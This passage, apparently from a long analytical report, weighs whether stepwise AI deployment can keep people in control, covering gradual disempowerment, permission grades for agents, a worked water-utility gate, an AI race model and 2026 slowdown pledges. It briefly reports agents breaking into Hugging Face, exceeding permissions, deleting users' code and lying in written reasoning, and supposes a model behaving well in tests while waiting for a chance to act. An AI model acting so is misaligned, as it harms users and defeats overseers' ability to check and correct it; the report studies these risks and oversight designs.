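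Arvind Narayanan also allows for such a break. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, he said the "normal technology" framework is correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He added that he takes the possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it, and that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Factories took about 40 years to reorganise around electric power, and he expects workplaces to need decades to reorganise around AI.

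Narayanan's concession is significant because his case for controlling AI in use rests on how earlier technologies spread, and a discontinuity by definition breaks that pattern. Slow adoption by workplaces would still limit the effect on jobs, but it would do little to limit an agent that can break into another company from inside a laboratory, because no workplace has to adopt the agent first.

### What car crashes can teach and catastrophes can't

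Crashes are frequent, mostly small and easy to count, so researchers can say with some confidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. A crash also kills few people at most, so others can investigate it. Even so, deaths are rare enough that measuring their rate takes a long time, as RAND's calculation of the mileage needed shows.

The same calculation gives almost no reassurance about a catastrophe that could happen only once. Suppose ten generations of AI pass without one. If the chance of catastrophe were the same each time, it could still be as high as 26% per generation, because a risk of that size would still produce ten safe generations in a row about 5% of the time. Showing that the risk was below 1% would take nearly 300 safe generations. Even 300 would not establish the risk from the next, because each generation is more capable than the last. As one participant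 in the discussion of the book puts it, "failure kills the observer", so a fatal result would never appear in the statistics.

Companies can count smaller AI failures, such as agents exceeding their permissions, per million tasks, much as Waymo records injuries per million miles. These figures are good evidence about ordinary misbehaviour by systems like those already in use. They are evidence about the risk of an AI takeover only if a takeover would have the same causes as ordinary misbehaviour, which is disputed.

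### Observations that would settle it

The most informative way to narrow the disagreement would be to test a developer's forecasts. Before training a new model, the developer could publish how often it expects the model to break rules in several kinds of situation, based only on what it learned from earlier models. An outside group would then measure the real rates with tests the developer had never seen. If the forecasts held for five or six generations, including some with large gains in ability, it would be hard to maintain that lessons don't carry over. If each model instead passed the test based on the last incident but failed a new one, the lessons would be real but too narrow to rely on. There are hints of this second pattern in Astra's results.

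Developers could also compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in monitored everyday use, under the same permissions and safeguards. Testers could allow for a gap that stayed constant, but if it widened as models became more capable, tests would become less useful as the need for them grew.

The useful measure for harm before release is the delay between the first sign of trouble and an effective response. In the Hugging Face case, that delay was about eight weeks, counted from the last week of May. If laboratories respond effectively to later internal incidents within minutes or hours, and outsiders can check the dates, then internal stages can protect people too.

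One participant in the discussion would set a stricter condition, requiring companies to nearly eliminate the failures they already test for before they build anything stronger. These failures include models deleting a user's code or lying in their written reasoning. Another warned that researchers who aim for zero will treat any drop in the failure rate as progress, even if they are only removing the failures they can see.

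None of this would fully answer Yudkowsky and Soares, since no test covers an AI that could win. But they and their critics expect different things before such an AI exists. If researchers found that a model had deliberately behaved well through several rounds of testing while waiting for a better opportunity, the first-try argument would become much stronger, even though they had caught it in time. If misaligned models keep giving themselves away early and clumsily, as the agents did in May, Christiano's account will look better with each generation, though only for systems about as capable as the latest one.

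## Whether people keep control as the steps add up

At a stage gate, an operator checks whether one system is ready for its next job, but nobody has to check how many jobs people have already handed over. A city might let software time its traffic lights, then schedule its buses, then choose which roads to repair, with good evidence that it was ready for each job. Twenty years later, the city might find that no official can run any of these services without the software. People could lose as much control this way as critics of a single push fear, even if no single step was a large risk.

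*The Architecture of AI Transformation* (Wolfe, Choe and Kidd, 2025) describes this drift in customer service. A company first uses a chatbot to draft replies for its staff. Once managers trust it, they let it answer whole categories of questions by itself, and eventually they may close an entire tier of the service. The company can justify each step as efficient, partly because it measures response times and cost per enquiry but not what its staff can still do. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often companies drift this way or how much skill their staff lose.

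### Institutions that need people less

In *Position*, a 2025 conference paper, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues apply the same worry to society as a whole and call it gradual disempowerment. They argue that governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. As AI takes over the work, that need falls, and so does the pressure to treat people well. No AI has to seize power for this to happen. Losses in one area also lead to losses in others, since whoever holds economic power can influence culture and politics, which affect the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent.

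An example with invented numbers shows how the pressure might fall. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers earn 60, and the government taxes all income at 30%. It collects 30, including 18 from wages, so a general strike would cost it more than half its revenue. Now suppose AI raises output to 1,000 while wages fall to 10. The government collects 300, including only 3 from wages, so it could ignore a strike almost indefinitely. It might pay everyone a generous income, but people would have much less leverage if it stopped.

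Oil states are a partial precedent, because many governments that live on oil revenue are only weakly accountable to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. People who have strong institutions before the money arrives may be able to keep them.

### Whether people would lose control to AI or to other people

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, accepts that most people might lose influence but doubts that everyone would. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that if wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and that governments could tax any money AI systems somehow earned for themselves. He finds it hard to see how the leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies would lose control if their AI were aligned, because it could warn them and help them coordinate. He guesses that a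 future in which everyone loses control despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Kulveit, replying to Davidson, argued that ownership on paper may not amount to control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how much to collect or how to spend it. Property rights also depend on a state that enforces them. A reply on Kulveit's behalf added that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, whereas a pensioner who loses his pension may have nothing.

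Another participant objected that British kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and James II was overthrown. Later monarchs gave up their remaining power more peacefully, with those examples in mind. This history supports Kulveit's claim that a title can outlast the power behind it, but it is poor evidence that people lose power without anybody noticing.

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. If an AI were wiser than the people it replaced and shared their goals, refusing to let it decide could be a serious mistake. Kulveit asks whose wishes such an AI would follow. If government AI serves the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves the president personally, the country moves towards dictatorship. Developers could solve the technical problem of making AI follow instructions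 without settling this political question.

Whether control passes to AI or to a few hundred rich people may make little difference to a person who owns no shares and holds no office, but it matters more for choosing a remedy. If the main danger is that a few people will hold most of the power, spreading ownership widely and protecting elections would help a great deal. If institutions can slip out of everyone's control, including their leaders', people also need to keep enough understanding and practical ability to run them.

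### Whether people would push back

Gradual change at least gives people time to respond. Davidson thinks they will understand the problem far better once it begins, and could use AI to help solve it, so much of the work can wait. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a related criticism from sociology. He finds that the work of Kulveit's group and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh both include feedback that increases the danger but none that limits it. Societies in these scenarios head for disaster without serious opposition, whereas people have often organised, fought over new technology and changed how it developed.

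The record of driverless cars supports Jedlička to some extent. Firefighters complained about Waymo's cars, a San Francisco supervisor proposed fines, and California barred the cars from freeways. But he uses history mainly to suggest what could happen, and he doesn't estimate how likely resistance is to succeed. He also expects that fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict, so resistance might not lead to an orderly correction.

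One of Kulveit's co-authors, also replying to Davidson, doubted that seeing the danger would be enough. Leaders might knowingly accept a bargain that kept them rich and powerful for a hundred years and left their AI in charge afterwards. Others would then have to accept similar bargains to keep up.

People can only correct a mistake later if they still have the means to do so. California could send Waymo's cars back to surface streets because everyone else on the freeway could still drive. Officials would have the same legal power in 2050, but if few people had learned to drive in the previous two decades, they would be much less free to use it because doing so would strand residents.

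### Why a step is hard to take back

The usual way to reverse automation is to give the job back to a person, who may no longer do it well. Bainbridge warned that operators lose skills they don't practise, and evidence from medicine suggests this may take only months.

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of this in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four Polish clinics had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The researchers compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors did without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those they did without it in the three months after. They measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

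| Examinations without AI | Number | With an adenoma found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the clinics introduced AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they didn't assign patients at random, and those examined without AI in the second period may have differed in other ways. The clinics also did many more examinations in that period, 1,382 including those with AI, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. The study is a reason to measure doctors' skill after introducing AI, but it doesn't prove that three months of AI makes them worse and can't show whether they would recover with practice.

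A clinic could find more adenomas overall with AI and still become worse at finding them without it. If it reported only its total detection rate, its managers would see an improvement and have no reason to check how well it does without AI.

Skill is often easier to restore than staff and equipment. Suppose a utility replaces 30 of its 40 control-room operators with software. It saves their wages immediately, but if it later wants operators again, training them may take two years, and the people who would have taught them have left. It may also have sold the manual controls or stopped buying spare parts for them. Reversing one software installation would then require a recruitment drive and a building project. A company that pays for this while its rivals stay automated may also lose customers, which gives managers another reason to continue automating.

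### Permission below capability

One way to slow the drift is to stop treating a system's ability as a reason to let it act. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe how their employer, the oil company ExxonMobil, tries to do this with AI agents. Its reviewers give each agent one grade for what it can do, from C1 to C5, and a separate grade for what it is allowed to do, from A1 to A5.

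| Permission | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | One limited task each time a person calls on it | Carry out the work with its help |
| A2 | Analyse and recommend | Decide, and take every action |
| A3 | Carry out a series of steps | Supervise, and approve or be able to undo the steps or limit their harm |
| A4 | Pursue a goal within fixed limits | Set the goal and limits, and handle exceptions |
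| A5 | Run operations under a general policy | Write the policy |

An agent's capability determines the highest level of permission it can receive. A C3 agent, which can plan and use software tools to finish a task that a person defines, can receive at most A3. The reviewers then consider how much harm the agent could do, whether anyone could undo that harm, and who would answer for it. They can grant any permission up to that maximum, or reject the system if it is too risky even at A1.

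ExxonMobil's engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year from oil and gas wells. An AI "copilot" helps them by searching records, reading equipment drawings, looking for signs of failure and calculating what size equipment a well needs. Zheng and colleagues rate it C3, so it could operate at A3, but the company keeps it at A2, where it presents findings and recommendations and an engineer decides what to do.

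They give several reasons for holding it back. The company has no independent record to check many of its answers against, and a correct reading often depends on an engineer's experience. Its mistakes could also be permanent, since a crew can't undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down the well. At A2, an engineer has a chance to catch a bad recommendation before anyone acts on it.

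The copilot could move up to A3 one task at a time. Each task would have to be narrow and reversible, and the company would need a dependable automatic check on the result. Choosing equipment to install underground isn't reversible, so it wouldn't qualify however capable the copilot became. Preparing a work order that a supervisor could cancel might eventually qualify.

Another ExxonMobil system, which finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, shows how those conditions work in practice. It is rated C4 and permitted to operate at A3 because staff can compare its output with the true data and reverse its repairs. Staff still approve the more consequential repairs, since a bad one can corrupt other data. If conditions change, the company can return the system to A2 without reassessing its ability. Google similarly moved its data-centre cooling system from advice to control.

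Zheng and colleagues report no accident rates, error counts or comparison with sites that lack the framework, so nobody outside the company can tell how well it works. The framework also doesn't stop engineers from losing skill or from checking the copilot's recommendations less carefully over time.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes four stages, from agents that only assist to agents that act within policies people can audit. An agent advances after it has proved reliable, and at every stage the operator can still escalate decisions to people or roll the agent back. The proposal is untested. It also reduces people's direct involvement as the agent improves. This is how people lose the ability to step back, because rolling back the software doesn't bring back operators who have retired.

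### Keeping a city able to run its own water

The numbers in this example are invented. A city of 200,000 people uses 2,000 cubic metres of water an hour on average and 3,000 at the summer peak. Pumps fill a hilltop reservoir that holds 24,000 cubic metres. The utility buys an AI system that can forecast demand and run the pumps when electricity is cheap, but at first allows it only to recommend a schedule. Operators decide whether to follow it.

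The utility wants at least 12,000 cubic metres in the reservoir at all times. If the pumps stopped at that level, the city would have six hours of water on an average day and four at the summer peak. A crew that can take over within an hour therefore has time to fix most problems.

Before the AI may run the pumps itself, with an operator supervising, it has to pass a gate:

- For 180 days, including the summer peak, none of its recommended schedules would have taken the reservoir below 12,000 cubic metres.
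- A mechanical float switch, which the AI can't override, starts the pumps if the level drops to 10,000.
- Every crew has run the pumps by hand for a full shift without the AI's advice.

The float switch is necessary because even a system that produced about six bad schedules a year would have about a 5% chance of getting through the 180 days without one. The gate covers only the pumps. The AI still only advises on chlorine, because an overdose could reach people's taps before anybody noticed.

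After the AI takes over the pumps, each of the utility's five crews still runs them by hand for one shift a month. That makes 60 shifts a year out of 1,095, or about 5.5%. If the AI would save $200,000 a year in electricity by running every shift, running those 60 by hand loses about $11,000 of that. The crews' wages cost far more, and a manager looking for savings will notice that the AI now does most of their work. The utility should count those wages as part of the price of the AI when deciding whether to buy it.

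The AI returns to an advisory role the same day if the reservoir drops below 12,000 cubic metres without a known cause, if its supplier replaces the underlying model, or if a crew takes more than an hour to gain control in a rehearsal. It stays in that role until the utility has fixed the cause, tested the new model or retrained the crew. The rehearsal condition applies even when the AI's own record is perfect, because the crew's failure means the city has lost its fallback. A shift supervisor can order the step back without anyone else's approval, but a step forward needs the approval of both the utility's board and the water regulator.

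These rules would keep one service under the city's control, but they would do little for residents who had lost their bargaining power elsewhere in the economy. They could also fail if several services relied on the same people. If the water, sewage and power departments all named the same 20 engineers to take over from the AI, each could still pass its own monthly rehearsals. The city would discover the shortage of engineers only by switching off the AI in all three departments on the same day, so it should rehearse that too.

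## Whether a stepwise path survives competition

A water utility can keep its AI in an advisory role for 180 days and lose nothing to a rival, because no other company supplies the city. If an AI laboratory waits that long, two competitors may pass it, and the most advanced systems will then come from companies that didn't wait. Even without rivals, delay can do harm if people die of something that the finished system would have prevented. A slower path therefore helps only if competitors don't overtake the developers who take it, and if the delay prevents more harm than it causes.

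### How rivalry lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the first of these problems with a small mathematical model in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned an ability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

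A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows how able anyone is, including itself, each one asks what it would gain by cutting its safety level by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But with probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams go on cutting until the gain equals the loss, which happens at

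s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ = 1, the results are:

| Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

If full safety cost $100 million and partial safety cost proportionally less, two bitter rivals would spend $50 million each and five would spend $20 million each. The two rivals would do better if each spent the full $100 million. Each would still win half the time, but its AI would always work, so its expected result would double from 0.25 to 0.5. Neither can risk going first, because the other would then win more often.

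In this model, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% if both rivals know each other's capabilities, because the leader then takes only as much care as its lead allows. Aschenbrenner hoped that a leading country would spend some of its lead on safety. At full enmity, the leader in the model spends its entire lead on safety, but disaster is still more likely than when nobody knows who is ahead, because most leads are small.

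The model fits driverless taxis badly because it has a single race with one winner, no customers, and nobody to enforce safety rules. Tesla has more registered cars than Waymo in Texas, but Waymo can still carry passengers in Phoenix. In the model, a team that cuts its precautions gains on the others, whereas Cruise lost its California permits after one badly handled crash. Waymo's slow expansion has survived competition so far, partly because a regulator could take a company off the road. No American regulator issues a comparable permit for training a powerful AI model.

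### China puts applications first

China is the main real case of a country putting applications first. In *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (August 2025), China's State Council told ministries and local governments to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It wants new smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The policy, usually known as AI Plus, also covers the running of cities, and the State Council wants planners to explore designing cities around such devices.

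Gong Ke, who directs an AI strategy institute at Nankai University, said at Davos in January 2026 that the document doesn't mention AGI or chips. He said the government understands the importance of both but puts more emphasis on spreading AI, according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*. He was right about AGI, but the State Council does promise support for new AI chips and very large computing clusters. It also wants more basic research on AI models. These measures could do a good deal to prepare for AGI even though the document doesn't use the term.

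The targets are also less demanding than they look. The State Council counts AI-equipped phones, computers, cars and watches as smart devices, and it doesn't say what the 70% is a percentage of. If it means people who own at least one such device, ordinary phone upgrades could meet much of the target without changing how hospitals work. The document puts applications first and sets dates for their adoption, but no target depends on a system first passing a safety test, although the document does call for security assessments and pilot sites.

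Several Chinese companies are pursuing AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called it his company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's main aim in AI, and later that year described a route to superintelligence. At Davos, Moonshot AI's president, Yutong Zhang, claimed that the company had built a model comparable with the best using only 1% of the resources of leading laboratories. Dowson Tong of Tencent took a different view, saying that people tend to imagine one big system when they talk about AI, while businesses use many kinds of model for different jobs.

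The Chinese state promotes AI field by field, while some of the country's best-known companies aim at AGI and release models along the way. Zhang said that from the first day her company never had "the luxury to just scale up the compute", partly because of American limits on chip exports. China's emphasis on applications may therefore partly reflect which chips its companies can buy. Since China hasn't given up AGI, its example is weak evidence that a country can do so under competitive pressure.

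### Who leads in adoption, and whether it matters

If putting applications first works, China should be ahead in using AI. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares three surveys that disagree.

| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
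| McKinsey, March 2025 | AI use in Greater China and North America | 56% | 57% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

These surveys are now more than a year old, and they count different things. An organisation where only one department uses AI can count as a user in the first survey, while most of its staff would count as non-users in the third. China can also have more users than the United States but a lower rate of use per person. CSIS calculates from Microsoft's percentages that China has about 150 million users and the United States has 58 million.

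China's lead looks clearer in factory robots, with about 2.03 million in operation in 2024 against 394,000 in the United States. But the population figures behind the CSIS calculation imply that China has about 4.4 times as many working-age people, so its lead per working-age person is only about 16%. American companies are well ahead in cloud computing, which makes it easier to supply new software to many firms at once. Some American adoption depends on Chinese laboratories. Airbnb, for instance, uses Alibaba's Qwen model in customer service.

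These figures may matter more than who has the best model. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries gain economic power far more by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries than by inventing it first. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools more widely and trained many more people to use them. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics, but American firms adopted computers more widely across the economy.

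On Ding's account, a country that tests AI carefully in one field after another could reach AGI second and lose little, as long as it trained enough engineers and its businesses kept adopting AI. Ding has also argued that China is better at producing new technology than at spreading it, and its low use of cloud computing fits that view, so his account doesn't imply that China is winning.

Ding's historical cases played out over decades, and none involved a machine that could speed up the invention of its successor. His theory is therefore a good guide to a slow contest between economies, but a much weaker guide to one that two laboratories could finish in a year.

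### The cost of waiting for better cars

In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then head of the American road safety agency, noted that 35,200 people had died on the country's roads the year before, and asked how many more would die while everyone waited for perfect driverless cars. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND tried to answer him in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) by comparing a policy of allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

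RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* covers 500 scenarios with different introduction dates and rates of adoption and improvement. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the permissive policy saved more lives than waiting in nearly all of them over 15 years. Over 30 years, waiting never saved more lives, and in some scenarios it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

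Cars that are only 10% safer would directly save few people. If they did a tenth of all driving in a country with 35,200 road deaths a year, they would prevent about 352. If cars that were 90% safer did 80% of the driving, they would prevent about 25,300. Reaching that later stage one year sooner would save as many lives as 72 years of the earlier stage. Most of the benefit in RAND's scenarios must therefore come from the assumption that earlier use makes cars improve sooner.

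Waymo's record gives that assumption some support, since real traffic revealed faults that testing had missed. But nobody has tried the 10% rule, and nobody could apply it to deaths because measuring the improvement would take too much driving. Kalra had earlier calculated with Paddock that detecting a 20% improvement in the death rate would take about 11 billion miles. Detecting a 10% improvement would take roughly four times as many.

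Waymo instead kept its fleet small while its cars improved. They have 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than average drivers in the same cities, which seems closer to RAND's strict standard than to its permissive one, although their death rate is still uncertain. But a fleet of a few thousand cars prevents very few of the country's road deaths. RAND's largest estimates of lives saved depend on mass adoption, which hasn't happened, and on continued public acceptance after early accidents. If cars barely safer than human drivers had spread quickly and provoked a national ban, the permissive policy could have delayed safer cars too.

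The same reasoning applies to AI for medicine, where delay also leads to deaths. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. But the worst case is far worse for AGI than for a car. In an example with invented numbers, delaying AGI by a year leads to 300,000 deaths because cures arrive later, and an AI catastrophe would kill 300 million people. The delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Nobody knows how much a year's delay would lower that chance.

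### The calls to slow down

Amodei thinks it would help a lot. He published his essay on 12 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and shortly after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a public warning. He wanted each leading company to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states.

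He saw little sense in a pause in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about dangerous ones. He believes current models can teach researchers a great deal, so "an extra year or two" of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a stepwise path becomes more useful as the steps approach AGI, but that is also when competition makes it hardest to spend a long time on each step.

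Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Neither man had endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could delay releasing what they built, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Delaying releases would leave the race between laboratories as it was and would not address harm that occurs before release.

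Governments were less willing to slow down. President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, dismissed Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance. The accusation had some basis. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei insisted a slowdown must not let China overtake, and that he supported keeping advanced chips from Chinese buyers. Those positions make it hard to ask China to slow down too.

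On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), described it as voluntary. In the race model, such an accord can reduce enmity a little, but a team that breaks it faces no penalty and still gains speed.

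### Delays and promises since October

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it.

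The company also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to security, monitoring and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller experiments continued, which will recover some of the lost time.

Anthropic added a rule aimed at recursive self-improvement. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using that model in research on more capable ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asks Congress for a legal speed limit, along with risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and some way to pace the whole industry. He still calls a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then develop powerful AI first.

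He wants the legal wait to last 60 to 90 days. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so the wait could last as long as the whole interval between two models. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay. If American companies lost 90 days with every generation and Chinese companies lost none, a six-month lead would disappear after two generations and a 12-month lead after four.

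That is a worst case, since staff could continue their research with the previous model during the wait. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so an American slowdown would probably slow them somewhat too. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's abilities improved. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and said it would publish its own scores. It also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed similar standards, and that its September pause had come at a "real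 competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Publishing scores could work against OpenAI's purpose. In the race model, teams take more risks when they can see one another's ability. An agreement to stop at a given threshold would need a common measure, which the scores could provide, but OpenAI has begun publishing them before any such agreement exists.

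Other developers have given little sign of slowing. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic itself released new models that month. AI leaders who promise restraint may also want a way out of it. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that each laboratory set itself a speed limit, which it could exceed if it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. The exception is reasonable for one company, but if two companies each consider the other reckless, neither will slow down.

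A law would remove that problem for American companies, but lawmakers would have to decide which companies to cover. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, accuses Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Leading models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, so the rules would also burden much smaller companies, according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*. Armstrong and colleagues found that fewer teams usually make a race safer. But a start-up that trains its models with a hundredth of the leaders' computation isn't in the race, so driving it out of business would help the incumbents a good deal without improving safety much.

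Anthropic's delay is also hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the training begin. Before going public in November, Anthropic told investors about a delay of "more than a month" and listed it among the risks of investing. Tech Trenches takes this as a sign that the company did move something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

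Embedded evaluators could settle such doubts by confirming the dates and how the company used the time. Mowshowitz reports that the laboratories have admitted evaluators but don't show them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. Until evaluators have that access, each company must rely on its competitors' own accounts of how long they waited.
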